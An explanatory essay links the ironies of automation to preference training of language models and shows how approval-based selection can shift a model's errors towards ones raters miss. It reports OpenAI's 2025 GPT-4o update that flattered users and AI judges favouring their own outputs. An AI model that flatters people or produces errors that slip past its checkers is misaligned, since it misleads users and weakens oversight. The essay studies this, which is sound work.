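# Why training AI on human approval differs from the classic ironies of automation

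## Background: the ironies of automation and training on human ratings

The ironies of automation are problems that arise when a machine takes over a task and a person stays on to supervise it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described them in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper on process industries such as power generation, with some examples from the flight deck. Her central observation was that automating a task can leave the human operator with harder work and less ability to do it. The paper became a classic of human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Strauch counted 1,800 works citing it on Google Scholar by November 2016, in a tribute also titled *Ironies of Automation* (2017).

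Preference training, a much newer subject, means training an AI model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, to produce outputs that get high ratings from people, or from a model that predicts those ratings. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In both automation and preference training, a person checks a machine's work and misses some of its mistakes.

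### Bainbridge's paper

In 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and investigators found operator errors among the causes. Strauch recounts that managers, designers and regulators responded with calls to remove operators from such systems altogether. Bainbridge's 1983 paper explained why that would not work. She defined an irony as a set of circumstances whose result is "the direct opposite of what might be expected", and found two in the attitude of designers who consider operators unreliable and want to eliminate them. The first is that designers' own mistakes can be a major source of operating problems. The second is that designers can automate only what they know how to automate, which leaves the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks for which nobody may have planned any support.

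The operator's remaining job is to watch the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong, and taking over requires manual skill. Bainbridge illustrated this with a step change, in which an operator moves the output of a process from one level to another. An experienced operator uses as few actions as possible and the output moves smoothly to its new level, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. This skill fades without use, especially the fine sense of how much to adjust and when. Someone who ran a plant by hand for years, but has since watched a computer run it, may therefore control it like a beginner when they take over. They will also have trouble telling whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy correction. Something has usually gone wrong by the time they take over, so they need more skill and less to do than average,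 but they have less skill and more to do.

Diagnosing a fault takes knowledge too, and Bainbridge expected this to decay in much the same way. People recall knowledge more easily when they use it often. They also learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens, so she put little faith in classroom instruction without practical exercises. Former manual operators supervised the automated plants of her day, and she worried that later recruits would never acquire the skills those plants relied on. Operators also need time to learn what the process is currently doing. In manual plants, they came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for it. An operator who has to intervene within seconds of an alarm doesn't have that time and must decide on very little information.

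Bainbridge thought watching was close to impossible, though it looks like the easy part of the job. Laboratory studies had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Adding an automatic alarm doesn't solve the problem, because somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working, and an operator will not closely check equipment that has run acceptably for a long time. Plants sometimes required operators to keep a written log so that they would look at the instruments, but people could write down numbers without noticing what they were.

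She considered another irony more serious. The company installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asked the operator to check that it does the job well. A computer following fully specified rules works faster than a person and takes more variables into account, so nobody can check in real time that it is following those rules correctly. The operator can only judge at some higher level whether its decisions look "acceptable". If the company brought in the computer because human judgement was inadequate to the task, it is hard to see what the operator could base that judgement on.

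Some of her points were about morale. She knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual. Monitoring is boring but carries heavy responsibility, and it gives operators no chance to maintain the skills that responsibility requires. She also remarked in passing that automatic control can hide a developing failure. Her last irony was that the automated systems that rarely need manual intervention may be the ones that need the greatest investment in operator training.

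Bainbridge argued mostly from other people's findings and from cases she knew, and collected no new data for the paper. Other evidence largely supports her. Christopher Wickens and Colin Kessel had already shown that people who controlled a system by hand detected its failures better than people who monitored an automatic controller, a result that Strauch singles out. Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, cites a study of major airlines that counted 26 accidents linked to automation from 1972 to 2013. In each of them, the pilots had serious trouble working out what the automation was doing and handling it correctly. The study shows that the trouble Bainbridge described occurred in cockpits, although a count of accidents cannot show how many the same automation prevented.

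### Why supervisors miss faults

Psychologists have since divided the monitoring problem into several effects, each with its own classic experiment. Together they make up what we can call the vigilance-based account, which attributes missed machine errors to the supervisor's state, whether fading attention, misplaced trust, lost skill or being used to seeing no faults. The effects are easy to confuse because a person fails to notice something in all of them, but the cause of the failure differs.

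The oldest is the vigilance decrement, the fall in detection as a watch goes on. Norman Mackworth, who studied radar watches for the Royal Air Force in the 1940s, had people watch a pointer move in steps around a blank clock face and report every double-length jump. They missed more jumps after the first half hour, and Bainbridge took her half-hour limit from this work. The decrement may seem to come from boredom, but it may instead arise because watching for occasional events is hard work and uses up a limited supply of attention. The second explanation has some support from driving simulators, where people who monitored a partly automated car for 40 minutes spotted fewer hazards as the drive went on, did worse when the monitoring was more demanding, and reported high workload and stress.

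Complacency, in the technical sense, depends less on how much time has passed than on what else the person has to do. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave 40 volunteers a flight simulation on a personal computer. In four 30-minute sessions, the volunteers did a tracking task by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine watched the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. They also had to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. For some volunteers, the routine's reliability (the share of malfunctions it detected) stayed either high or low for the whole experiment. For others, it switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes under automation, volunteers with the constant routine detected far fewer of its failures than those with the variable one. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Dietrich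 Manzey reports that people detected on average about 33% of failures when reliability was constant and 82% when it varied.

When system monitoring was the only task, however, people detected failures very efficiently, and the automation's reliability made no difference. This is the main reason to distinguish complacency from the vigilance decrement. If attention had simply declined with time, people who only monitored should have missed more failures too. (Half an hour is a short watch by Mackworth's standards, so the result does not contradict him.) The losses came from how people divided their attention between the tasks they did by hand and the one they had left to the automation. The word "complacency" describes this loosely at best. Parasuraman and colleagues put it in quotation marks, and their constant-reliability group included people whose automation was consistently poor and who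 had little reason to trust it. The constancy of the automation's performance seems to have caused at least part of the losses.

Automated advice can also lead people into error. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick used the term automation bias for people's tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of looking for information themselves. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) described their best-known experiment, in which 80 student volunteers flew a basic flight simulator, half with only the instruments and half with an automated aid as well. The aid was reliable but imperfect, and the students without it performed much better. Students with the aid made errors of omission, in which they failed to respond to events that the instruments showed but the aid did not report, and errors of commission, in which they followed the aid's recommendations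 even though the instruments contradicted them.

Omission errors look much like complacency, and Parasuraman and Manzey argued in their review that the two phenomena overlap, with attention at the centre of both. They found both in experts and novices, and concluded that neither simple practice nor instruction eliminates them. Commission errors are more distinctive because they require a machine that proposes something, so a tired guard watching a silent screen cannot make one. Commission errors are also the classic effect closest to accepting a wrong answer from a chatbot, since in both cases the person goes along with a specific false claim.

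The remaining effect, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect, is that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner published the standard demonstration in 2005. Their observers looked for tools among other objects in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. They missed about 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and about 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. At the higher miss rate, a screener checking a thousand bags, ten of which hold a weapon, would miss about three weapons but still be right about more than 99% of the bags, provided that false alarms are few.

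That arithmetic partly explains the effect. In signal detection theory, the standard mathematical treatment of such tasks, a person's performance depends on how well they can tell a target from its surroundings and on their criterion, the amount of evidence they demand before reporting one. If "nothing there" is nearly always the right answer, it makes sense to demand more evidence or stop looking sooner, but the person then misses more targets even though their eyesight and skill haven't changed. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, treat the effect as a shift in this criterion. They also note that targets turn up in well under 1% of cases in cancer screening and airport baggage checks.

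Haste accounts for some of the misses. Observers who can correct their last response often catch the mistake, which has led some psychologists to doubt that rarity is a general cause of high miss rates. But most later work has found that the effect persists. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that it appears in trained radiologists and airport security officers as well as laboratory volunteers. The paper also reports that drivers notice road hazards less when hazards become rare, and that many attempts to reduce the effect have achieved little. This is a problem for people who supervise automation, because each improvement to a machine makes its remaining failures rarer and so easier to miss.

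### The ironies restated for generative AI

The human factors researcher Endsley argues that all of Bainbridge's original ironies still apply to AI, and adds five new ones. The first, that AI is "still not that intelligent", has become outdated fastest. The other four concern how people understand and respond to AI. As AI grows more adaptive, people find it harder to form an accurate picture of how it works. As it grows more capable, they get worse at compensating for its weaknesses, partly because they cannot tell when their own understanding of the situation has worsened. In one study of Tesla drivers, 46% believed that the autopilot improved their awareness of the situation, while 45% reported that they had become more complacent. Users, and often developers, cannot see the biases a model picked up from its training data. Fluent language also removes cues that people normally use to decide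 how far to believe a statement, such as its source or signs of conflicting data.

Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2024), in *Ironies of Generative AI*, stay closer to the daily work of programmers, writers and designers. They mainly describe a shift from producing things to evaluating them. People who used to write code now spend long stretches reading code they did not write, which one programmer likened to proofreading, and some only skim it. In an early comparison, programmers failed to complete their tasks more often with GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code, than with ordinary autocomplete, and they were no faster when they did finish. The tools in these studies are now several generations old, so the productivity figures are a poor guide to current systems, but the description of the reviewer's position has held up better. Simkute and colleagues also complain that AI tools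 rearrange the order in which people work, interrupt them with suggestions, and make easy tasks easier while making hard ones harder.

Endsley discusses the confident tone of the machine's output, and Simkute and colleagues mention subtle bugs of a kind that a human programmer would not introduce. But both papers mostly describe the human's situation and propose ways to improve it: clearer displays, better explanations, more practice, and a sensible division of labour. They say less about how training leads a model to make its errors.

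### Training on human ratings

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. It can then continue almost any passage fluently, but it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions, because a plausible continuation of a question may be another question. Developers want helpful and accurate answers, but nobody knows how to write down a formula for those. Preference training instead relies on people comparing two answers and saying which they like better.

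The process begins with a person comparing or grading several outputs that the model produced for the same request. Comparing is often easier, since two people may agree about which answer is better but disagree about whether it deserves a six or an eight. For InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and had them rank four to nine outputs at a time. Each ranking gave many comparisons, since four outputs form six pairs and nine form 36.

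Human judgements are slow and expensive, and training needs far more of them than any team of contractors could supply. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to predict the ratings. It takes a request and an output and returns a number. The developers adjust it until the outputs people preferred tend to get higher numbers than the ones they didn't choose. It can then score outputs that no person has seen.

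In the last step, the developers use these scores to adjust the original model. The model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a learning algorithm changes the model slightly so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely and answers like the low-scoring ones less likely. This cycle repeats many times. Developers usually also penalise the model for drifting too far from its starting behaviour. No person needs to be present during this stage, because the reward model stands in for the human raters.

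The recipe has many variants. Some methods drop the separate reward model and adjust the language model directly on the recorded comparisons. Some developers use customers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, or have another AI model compare outputs according to written guidelines. The people involved have different roles. A rater judges outputs to produce training data, a user judges them while using the product, and an operator, in Bainbridge's sense, supervises a working system. One person can have more than one role. For example, a customer who clicks on a thumbs-up is both a user and a rater.

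Raters and users both make mistakes, which we can sort in a small table. We assume that every output is either correct or wrong, and that a judge either approves or rejects it.

| | Judge approves | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is correct** | Correct approval | False rejection |
| **Output is wrong** | False approval | Correct rejection |

The false approval rate is the share of wrong outputs that a human judges to be correct. In terms of the table, it is the number of false approvals divided by the total of the bottom row:

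false approval rate = wrong outputs approved ÷ all wrong outputs

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 60 correct and 40 wrong, and the judge approves 54 of the correct answers and 10 of the wrong ones. The false approval rate, which is the share of wrong answers that the judge approves, is 10 out of 40, or 25%. It is easily confused with the share of approved answers that are wrong, which is 10 out of 64, or about 16%. Now suppose the model improves until 80 of its answers are correct and 20 are wrong, while the judge still approves 90% of correct answers and 25% of wrong ones. The judge then approves 72 correct answers and 5 wrong ones, so only about 6% of approved answers are wrong, but the false approval rate is still 25%. A more accurate model can therefore make approved answers much safer to rely on without making the judge any more likely to catch a wrong answer.

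The two fields use opposite terms for the same kind of lapse, which can mislead readers. In both, a person fails to catch something that was there. AI researchers call the false approval rate the "false positive rate" because a positive verdict in their work means "correct". In Wolfe's experiment, a positive verdict meant that the observer had found the target, so an overlooked tool was a miss, or false negative.

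## Is classic automation indifferent to its operator?

A pump bearing in a chemical plant wears out because of load, heat and poor lubrication. It wears at the same rate whether the operator on shift is a veteran who would hear the pump's sound change or a trainee who would not. We can call this indifference to the operator, meaning that what the operator would notice has no effect on which faults occur. The definition covers faults from every source, including wear, weather, bad installation and mistakes in the design or the software.

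A thought experiment turns the definition into a test. Keep the machine, its job and its surroundings the same, and replace supervisor A with supervisor B, who notices different things. The machine is indifferent if, for every kind of fault,

probability that the fault arises under A = probability that it arises under B

Automation is indifferent to its operator if the operator affects only the chance that somebody catches a fault, not which faults arise. The faults present on a given day can still depend on the operator. Operators repair what they notice, so an old plant gradually accumulates problems that nobody has noticed. But repairing one noisy pump doesn't make the next pump fail more quietly.

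A machine that is indifferent to its operator can still have faults that are hard to see. *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019) reviews a 1968 simulator study in which pilots watched an autopilot fly the final approach. They missed 39 of 216 failures (18%) in which the autopilot went dead, but 5 of 216 (2%) in which it drifted off at a quarter of a degree per second. In a 1997 study, pilots took up to 263 seconds to respond to a slowly drifting attitude indicator, but under five seconds when the aircraft began to roll sharply. The experimenters chose these failures, so the figures show how much visibility varies but not how often each failure happens in service. An indifferent machine can have any mix of easily noticed and hard-to-notice failures, including one in which most are hard to notice.

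Indifference here concerns what causes a machine's faults, not whether its designer considered the operator. A designer may spend years studying control rooms and build excellent displays, but the displays don't change when the bearing wears out. That machine is indifferent in the same sense as one whose designer never thought about the operator and made it miserable to supervise.

### Camouflage

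Bainbridge's paper describes a case in which classic automation may not seem indifferent to its operator, because it hides faults from them. She thought sudden breakdowns were relatively easy to identify, but warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by correcting for the changes the failure causes, so that no trend appears until the process is beyond control.

Suppose a tank supplies a process with 50 litres of water a minute. A controller keeps the level steady by adjusting an inlet valve, which can pass at most 80 litres a minute. A seam starts to leak, and the leak grows by one litre a minute every hour. Each time the level dips slightly, the controller opens the valve a little further.

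| Hours since the leak began | Leak (litres/min) | Inflow (litres/min) | Level gauge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | steady |
| 10 | 10 | 60 | steady |
| 20 | 20 | 70 | steady |
| 30 | 30 | 80 (valve fully open) | steady |
| 40 | 40 | 80 | falling by 10 litres/min |

An operator who watches the level sees nothing wrong for 30 hours, and then has to find a large leak with no spare capacity left to hold the level steady during the search. The controller responds only to the gap between the measured level and the target, so it would compensate in the same way if the operator watched the valve instead. The leak would grow at the same rate, but the operator could spot it on the first day. The controller conceals the leak, but nothing selected that fault over others for keeping the gauge steady.

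Engineers tuned the controller to keep the level steady because the process needs it. This also steadies the gauge the operator watches, but they would have tuned the controller the same way for an operator who never looked at the gauge.

Control engineers know this problem well. *Early warning signals for loss of control* (2025) describes a related version, in which a controller holds a system at its target while the system loses stability, and the trouble becomes apparent only when failure is imminent. In *Monitoring Model Drift in Feedback-Controlled Systems via Efficacy and Efficiency Metrics*, Baldo, Tamssaouet and colleagues use the controller's effort to detect faults. For each time window, they sum the squared control signal to measure effort and, separately, the squared gap between target and output to measure error. They learn how the two normally relate and raise an alarm when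 that relationship changes permanently. In the tank, the error stays near zero while the effort climbs from the first hour. The team tested the method only in simulations, where it detected gradual faults well before the output visibly suffered.

Bainbridge proposed much the same in 1983, writing that the automatic equipment should also monitor unusual movements in the variables. She concluded that automatic systems "should fail obviously", because a gradual decline is hard to monitor. She thought machines should not copy the human ability to get worse gradually instead of collapsing, though a common view of the time counted this "graceful degradation" as an advantage people had over machines.

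In August 2001 a real leak of this sort nearly killed 306 people. An Air Transat Airbus was flying from Toronto to Lisbon when a fuel line in its right engine cracked. To control the centre of gravity, an automatic system pumped fuel forward from the tail, sending more to the lighter wing, which was the right one because of the leak. GPIAA's *All Engines-out Landing Due to Fuel Exhaustion* (2004), the Portuguese investigators' report, estimates that this transfer delayed the warning of a fuel imbalance by about 15 minutes. When the warning came, 55 minutes into the leak, the aircraft had lost 6.65 tons of fuel. Working from memory, the pilots then opened a valve that let the left wing's fuel reach the leak too. Both engines stopped, and the pilots glided the aircraft to a landing in the Azores.

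According to *Airbus A330-243*, a case study by the US Federal Aviation Administration, nobody had foreseen that the fuel transfer system would send extra fuel to a leaking tank and so keep the crew from noticing the leak. That alone would not prove the system was indifferent to its operators, since training can also favour effects that nobody intended. Better evidence is that the system transferred fuel according to tank quantities and the centre of gravity, and no earlier crew's failure to notice a leak had shaped how it did this.

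### Norman on feedback

A few years after Bainbridge, the cognitive scientist Donald Norman took up the same kind of accident in *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989). He argued that the harm people blamed on too much automation came from too little feedback. In 1985 a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power in its outer right engine, and the autopilot held the aircraft steady until it could no longer compensate. The aircraft then rolled and fell 31,500 feet before the crew recovered it.

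Norman asked the reader to imagine a captain who hands control to the first officer instead of the autopilot. The first officer would probably mention that the aircraft seemed to need more and more correction, and somebody would look into it. An autopilot makes the same corrections without reporting them. The information was available in the cockpit, because the autopilot physically turns the control wheel, but a slowly turning wheel doesn't attract much attention. Norman took part in an informal simulator rerun of another incident, a fuel leak, and the second officer missed the position of the wheel even though he had read the report on the original flight.

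The comparison slightly overstates how well human crews communicate, as another of Norman's cases shows. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed on Cape Cod after its captain became incapacitated during the approach. The first officer did not realise, because this captain hardly ever answered him anyway. No automation was involved, so the case fits Norman's argument that silence causes the harm, whether a person or a machine is flying. Replacing the autopilot with a colleague therefore does not guarantee better communication.

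Norman thought the feedback was missing because the automatic equipment doesn't need it. A designer asked for a device that controls something has finished once the device controls it, so nobody works on showing the operator what the machine is doing. Norman's remedy, equipment that signals when it is compensating more than usual, would help crews catch the 747's failing engine earlier, but it wouldn't change how often the engine fails.

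### Borderline cases

Alarms are harder to classify, because people adjust them in response to complaints. On Guam, a radar system warned air traffic controllers when an aircraft flew too low. It produced so many nuisance alerts that staff restricted it to a ring 54 to 55 nautical miles out, which practically switched it off. They reportedly meant this as a stopgap (US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology*, 1997), but the restriction was still in force in August 1997, when Korean Air flight 801 crashed on its approach to the island. The NTSB attributed the accident mainly to the crew, but counted the disabled warning as a contributing cause (findings reproduced in FAA, 2022). The warning would have sounded about 64 seconds before impact, early enough for controllers to alert the pilots.

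Staff chose this setting based on what bothered people in the radar room. A false alarm interrupts somebody every time, while a missing alarm goes unnoticed until an aircraft needs it. Tuning the system to reduce annoyance therefore replaces errors that operators notice with errors that they don't. The automation was not entirely indifferent to its operators in this case, but the departure was small because it involved only one setting and the staff presumably understood what they were switching off.

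Hospitals face the same choice in a milder form. In *Alarm Management in Intensive Care*, nurses consulted physicians and adjusted thresholds to avoid unnecessary alarms. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* estimates that lower limits combined with a ten-second delay could cut low-oxygen alarms by up to 55% and slow-pulse alarms by up to 97%. The data could not show which of those alarms would have led to something worse. It is therefore easier to count the alarms avoided than the harm from missed warnings, although staff who see the patients have other ways to find out that a threshold is too lax.

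The software in Volkswagen's diesel cars was not indifferent to its supervisor. It recognised official emissions tests and turned the full emissions controls on only while a test lasted. In normal driving, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. The EPA's violation notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, lists the inputs the software used, which were the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had run and the air pressure. These matched the official test procedure. Volkswagen chose when the cars would pollute based on what the inspector could see. The supervisor who mattered was the regulator, not the driver, so a claim that automation is indifferent has to specify to whom.

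Not every carmaker necessarily did this. Vimal (2026) reports in *Carmakers win bulk of first UK High Court diesel emissions ruling* that the court rejected most of the "dieselgate" claims against Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Nissan, Renault and Stellantis's Peugeot-Citroën-DS division.

Volkswagen needed people who intended to cheat. In some driving and robot systems, the supervisor's judgement affects what the machine learns without any such intention. *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2018), by Alex Kendall and colleagues, trained a model to drive as far as it could before a safety driver took over. In 2023, Jianlan Luo and colleagues described a method for robots that directly penalises the behaviour that led a person to step in. Training therefore shapes the model's whole way of moving according to when the human reacts. A dangerous manoeuvre lowers the score if the driver notices it, but if the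 driver overlooks it, as when the car passes too close to an unseen cyclist, it counts as good driving. If the driver's attention fades late in a shift, that affects the training too. Crashes are an exception because they end the drive whatever the driver noticed.

Recommender systems, which choose what to show people on a website, can learn from clicks in much the same way. Users decide whether to click after seeing only a title and a small picture, so training on clicks selects whatever looks good before they can judge its quality. Paul Covington, Jay Adams and Emre Sargin, engineers at YouTube, wrote in 2016 that ranking by click rate often promoted deceptive videos that viewers did not finish. They trained their model to predict watch time instead. Viewers know more about a video once they are watching it, though they can still watch a false documentary to the end and enjoy it.

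At the airport, smugglers choose what to hide and where with the inspector in mind. In 2014 Keaton Mowery, Eric Wustrow and colleagues tested a model of full-body scanner that US airports had used. Metal and the background both appeared dark in its images, so a pistol held beside the body disappeared. A smuggler with a scanner to practise on could keep adjusting the hiding place until the image looked clean. The scanner's faults may not depend on the person at the screen, but smugglers design the threats to get past that person. The laboratory studies of rare targets leave this out, since the experimenters were not trying to find hiding places that observers overlook.

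### A matter of degree

Even ordinary engineering isn't perfectly indifferent to the operator. Engineers test a machine before delivery and fix the faults they find, so the design faults that remain tend to be ones the tests miss. To the extent that operators miss the same things as testers, the remaining faults also tend to be ones operators miss. But engineers repeat this cycle only a limited number of times, and many later faults come from wear, weather and bad luck.

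Judgement can also lead to design changes that help the supervisor. After the Air Transat accident, US regulators required an alert for when the available fuel falls below what the aircraft needs to reach its destination. The alert must come early enough for a safe diversion and account for leaks and abnormal transfers between tanks. Investigators had worked out what the crew missed, and the rule made it easier to see. They could do this because they had the broken fuel line and the flight data to examine afterwards. Someone who has only the supervisor's verdict can't tell an overlooked fault from a good performance.

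A system is therefore less indifferent to its supervisor when the supervisor's judgement can change more of its behaviour, and when less independent evidence corrects that judgement. At Guam, operators' complaints changed one warning. In preference training, ratings can change almost anything a model writes, and for many requests nobody checks the answer by other means.

Whether a system is indifferent to the people who check it doesn't depend on whether it uses AI. Volkswagen's engineers used conventional software to deceive their inspector. A program that learns chess by playing against itself improves through wins and losses, so the blunders it makes don't depend on which ones a spectator would notice. A language model trained only to predict text is also close to indifferent to the raters who will later judge it, but this changes once developers start to train it on the raters' judgments.

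## How selection by approval can favour errors that raters miss

Preference training makes a model's outputs more like the ones raters approved. Raters approve some kinds of wrong output far more often than others, so this training can shift the model's errors towards the kinds they approve more often.

We can call an error hidden from a judge if that judge, with the information, time and skill available, will usually accept it, and visible if the judge will usually catch it. The same error can be hidden from one person and visible to another. In a small pretest for *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026), a programmer and two clinical psychologists looked for problems in a software specification that contained planted errors. All three noticed an ethical problem, but only the programmer flagged a passage that would let an attacker insert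 commands into the database.

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Training makes an output more likely when raters approve of it.
2. Raters approve some errors more often than others.
3. The model can produce both the errors that raters tend to approve and the errors they tend to reject.
4. Therefore, training shifts the errors that remain towards the ones raters approve.

### Do the premises hold?

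Premise 1 is close to how developers describe their work. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company rates a model's responses and updates the model to make higher-rated ones more likely. But these ratings combine many signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe as well as whether users like them, so a flattering answer that pleases the user can still lose points for being wrong.

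On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, whose training included a new signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes that this and other changes weakened its main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). The updated model validated users' doubts and fuelled their anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April. Users' approval had also influenced the decision to release the update. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but users in a small trial seemed to like it, and the company sided with the users.

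Where a program checks the answer, for example by running tests on code, human approval may play no part. A wrong program that passes the tests then counts as correct, whatever a person would think of it. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of such methods, warns that automatic scoring changes the source of error. AI judges, for instance, are influenced by the order and length of answers and tend to favour their own. If a model judges its own outputs, the model and the judge may adapt to the same errors, until the judge marks every output correct. Selection by an AI judge can therefore still favour errors that the judge misses.

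Raters' judgements are usually used to train a reward model, which then guides the AI's training, and the reward model may not pick up every mistake the raters make. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) corrupted the labels used to train reward models and found that the reward signal fell by half only when between a sixth and a third of the labels were corrupted. A few mistakes by raters therefore probably do little damage. But the standard accuracy measure for reward models barely changed, so a developer who relied on it would not have noticed the problem.

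There is good evidence that raters accept some errors. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained AI models to critique other models' work. These critics found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked "flawless", and most of the tasks did not involve code. But premise 2 requires raters to miss some kinds of error systematically. If they overlooked a quarter of all errors at random, every kind of error would have the same chance of approval, and training would make errors rarer without changing the mix.

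A language model that answers many kinds of questions easily satisfies premise 3. The errors in the "flawless" data came from a model, so that model could produce errors that raters miss, and chatbots also make obvious errors, as most users have seen. But the premise can fail for a particular request. If a model always answers a question correctly, raters have no errors to choose between.

### A worked example

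Suppose that 60% of a model's outputs are correct, 30% contain a visible error and 10% contain a hidden error. Raters approve 90% of the correct outputs, 10% of the visible errors and 80% of the hidden ones. The developer then trains the model to reproduce only the approved outputs. We assume the training works perfectly, so the new model's outputs have the same mix as the approved ones.

Of 100 outputs, raters approve 65, of which 54 are correct, 3 have visible errors and 8 have hidden errors. The new model is therefore correct 83% of the time (54 out of 65). The table shows what happens if the developer repeats the process with the same raters.

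| Rounds of selection | Correct | Visible errors | Hidden errors | Wrong but approved, per 100 outputs | False approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 30.0% | 10.0% | 11.0 | 27.5% |
| 1 | 83.1% | 4.6% | 12.3% | 10.3 | 60.9% |
| 2 | 87.9% | 0.5% | 11.6% | 9.3 | 76.9% |
| 10 | 95.1% | 0.0% | 4.9% | 3.9 | 80.0% |

After one round, the false approval rate has risen from 27.5% to about 61%, although the raters are as attentive and skilled as before. Selection removed most of the visible errors, which raters were good at catching, so most of the remaining errors are hidden. A researcher who saw only the two rates might conclude that the raters had become tired or too trusting.

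Yet the model is clearly better. It makes fewer than half as many errors, and raters approve slightly fewer wrong outputs, 10.3 per 100 instead of 11. A user with the same judgement as the raters can also rely on approved answers a little more, since about 12% of them are now wrong, down from 17%. Total harm has not increased, even though the false approval rate has.

The improvement would have been larger if the raters had missed errors at random. Suppose they approved 27.5% of errors of every kind. They would start with the same 11 wrong approvals, and one round would bring accuracy to the same 83%. But the false approval rate would stay at 27.5%, so only 4.7 outputs per 100 would be wrong but approved. In this example, the raters' systematic blind spot accounts for the difference between 4.7 and 10.3.

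Now suppose the other numbers stay the same, but raters approve hidden errors 95% of the time, slightly more often than they approve correct answers. This could happen if the correct answer is complicated or unwelcome and the wrong one is neat.

| Rounds of selection | Correct | Visible errors | Hidden errors | Wrong but approved, per 100 outputs | False approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 30.0% | 10.0% | 12.5 | 31.3% |
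| 1 | 81.2% | 4.5% | 14.3% | 14.0 | 74.6% |
| 2 | 83.9% | 0.5% | 15.6% | 14.9 | 92.3% |
| 10 | 77.7% | 0.0% | 22.3% | 21.1 | 95.0% |
| 34 | 48.8% | 0.0% | 51.2% | 48.6 | 95.0% |

The first two rounds go much as before because they mostly remove visible errors, but after that accuracy falls. Each round multiplies the ratio of hidden errors to correct answers by 0.95 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.056, and after 34 rounds hidden errors outnumber correct answers. By then raters approve about 93% of outputs, up from 67% at the start, so anyone who tracked only approval would see steady progress.

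Whether selection eventually makes the model worse depends on how much approval hidden errors get compared with correct answers. Either way, hidden errors become a larger share of all errors, because that depends only on how much approval they get compared with visible ones. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in the evaluation of language models, similarly argues that in preference training generally, the behaviour the developer wanted may improve, stagnate or decline as the score rises, so somebody has to measure which occurred.

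On hard questions, the model may produce no correct answers. If it is always wrong and makes three visible errors for every hidden one, then at the original approval rates, one round of selection raises the raters' approval from 27.5% to about 61%, while accuracy stays at zero.

### The mathematics

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves a theorem about which behaviours become more common under preference training. The paper focuses on when training makes a model agree more with users' mistaken beliefs, but the theorem holds for any behaviour.

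Take a single request. Let p(y) be the probability that the model gives the output y before preference training, and q(y) the probability afterwards. The reward r(y) is the score that the reward model gives to y. Shapira and colleagues treat training as a choice of q that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

average reward under q − (1/β) × KL(q, p)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the trained model has moved from the original. It is the average of log(q(y)/p(y)) over outputs drawn from the trained model, and it is zero if training changed nothing. Subtracting it is the usual way to penalize the model for drifting too far. The positive number β is the optimization pressure, or how strongly training pushes the model towards high-scoring outputs and away from its starting behaviour. A large β makes the penalty small.

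This problem has an exact solution:

q(y) = p(y) × e^(βr(y)) ÷ Z

Training multiplies each output's original probability by a weight, e^(βr(y)), which grows exponentially with the reward. It then divides by Z, the average weight over the original model's outputs, so that the probabilities add up to one. If β is 2 and one output scores a point higher than another, training multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by e², or about 7.4, in favour of the higher-scoring output.

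The worked example follows the same formula, with the natural logarithm of an output's approval rate as the reward and the number of rounds as β. The weight is then the approval rate raised to the power β, so after two rounds a correct answer has a weight of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

The theorem concerns how common a behaviour becomes. Let g(y) be 1 if an output shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. Then

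share of outputs with the behaviour after training − share before = Cov(g, e^(βr)) ÷ Z

Cov is the covariance, taken over the original model's outputs. It is positive if outputs with the behaviour have above-average weights and negative if they have below-average weights. Since Z is always positive, a behaviour becomes more common exactly when it covaries positively with the weight in the original model. For a behaviour that is simply present or absent, the change also equals

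s × (1 − s) × (m₁ − m₀) ÷ Z

where s is the behaviour's original share, m₁ is the average weight of outputs that show it, and m₀ is the average weight of those that don't.

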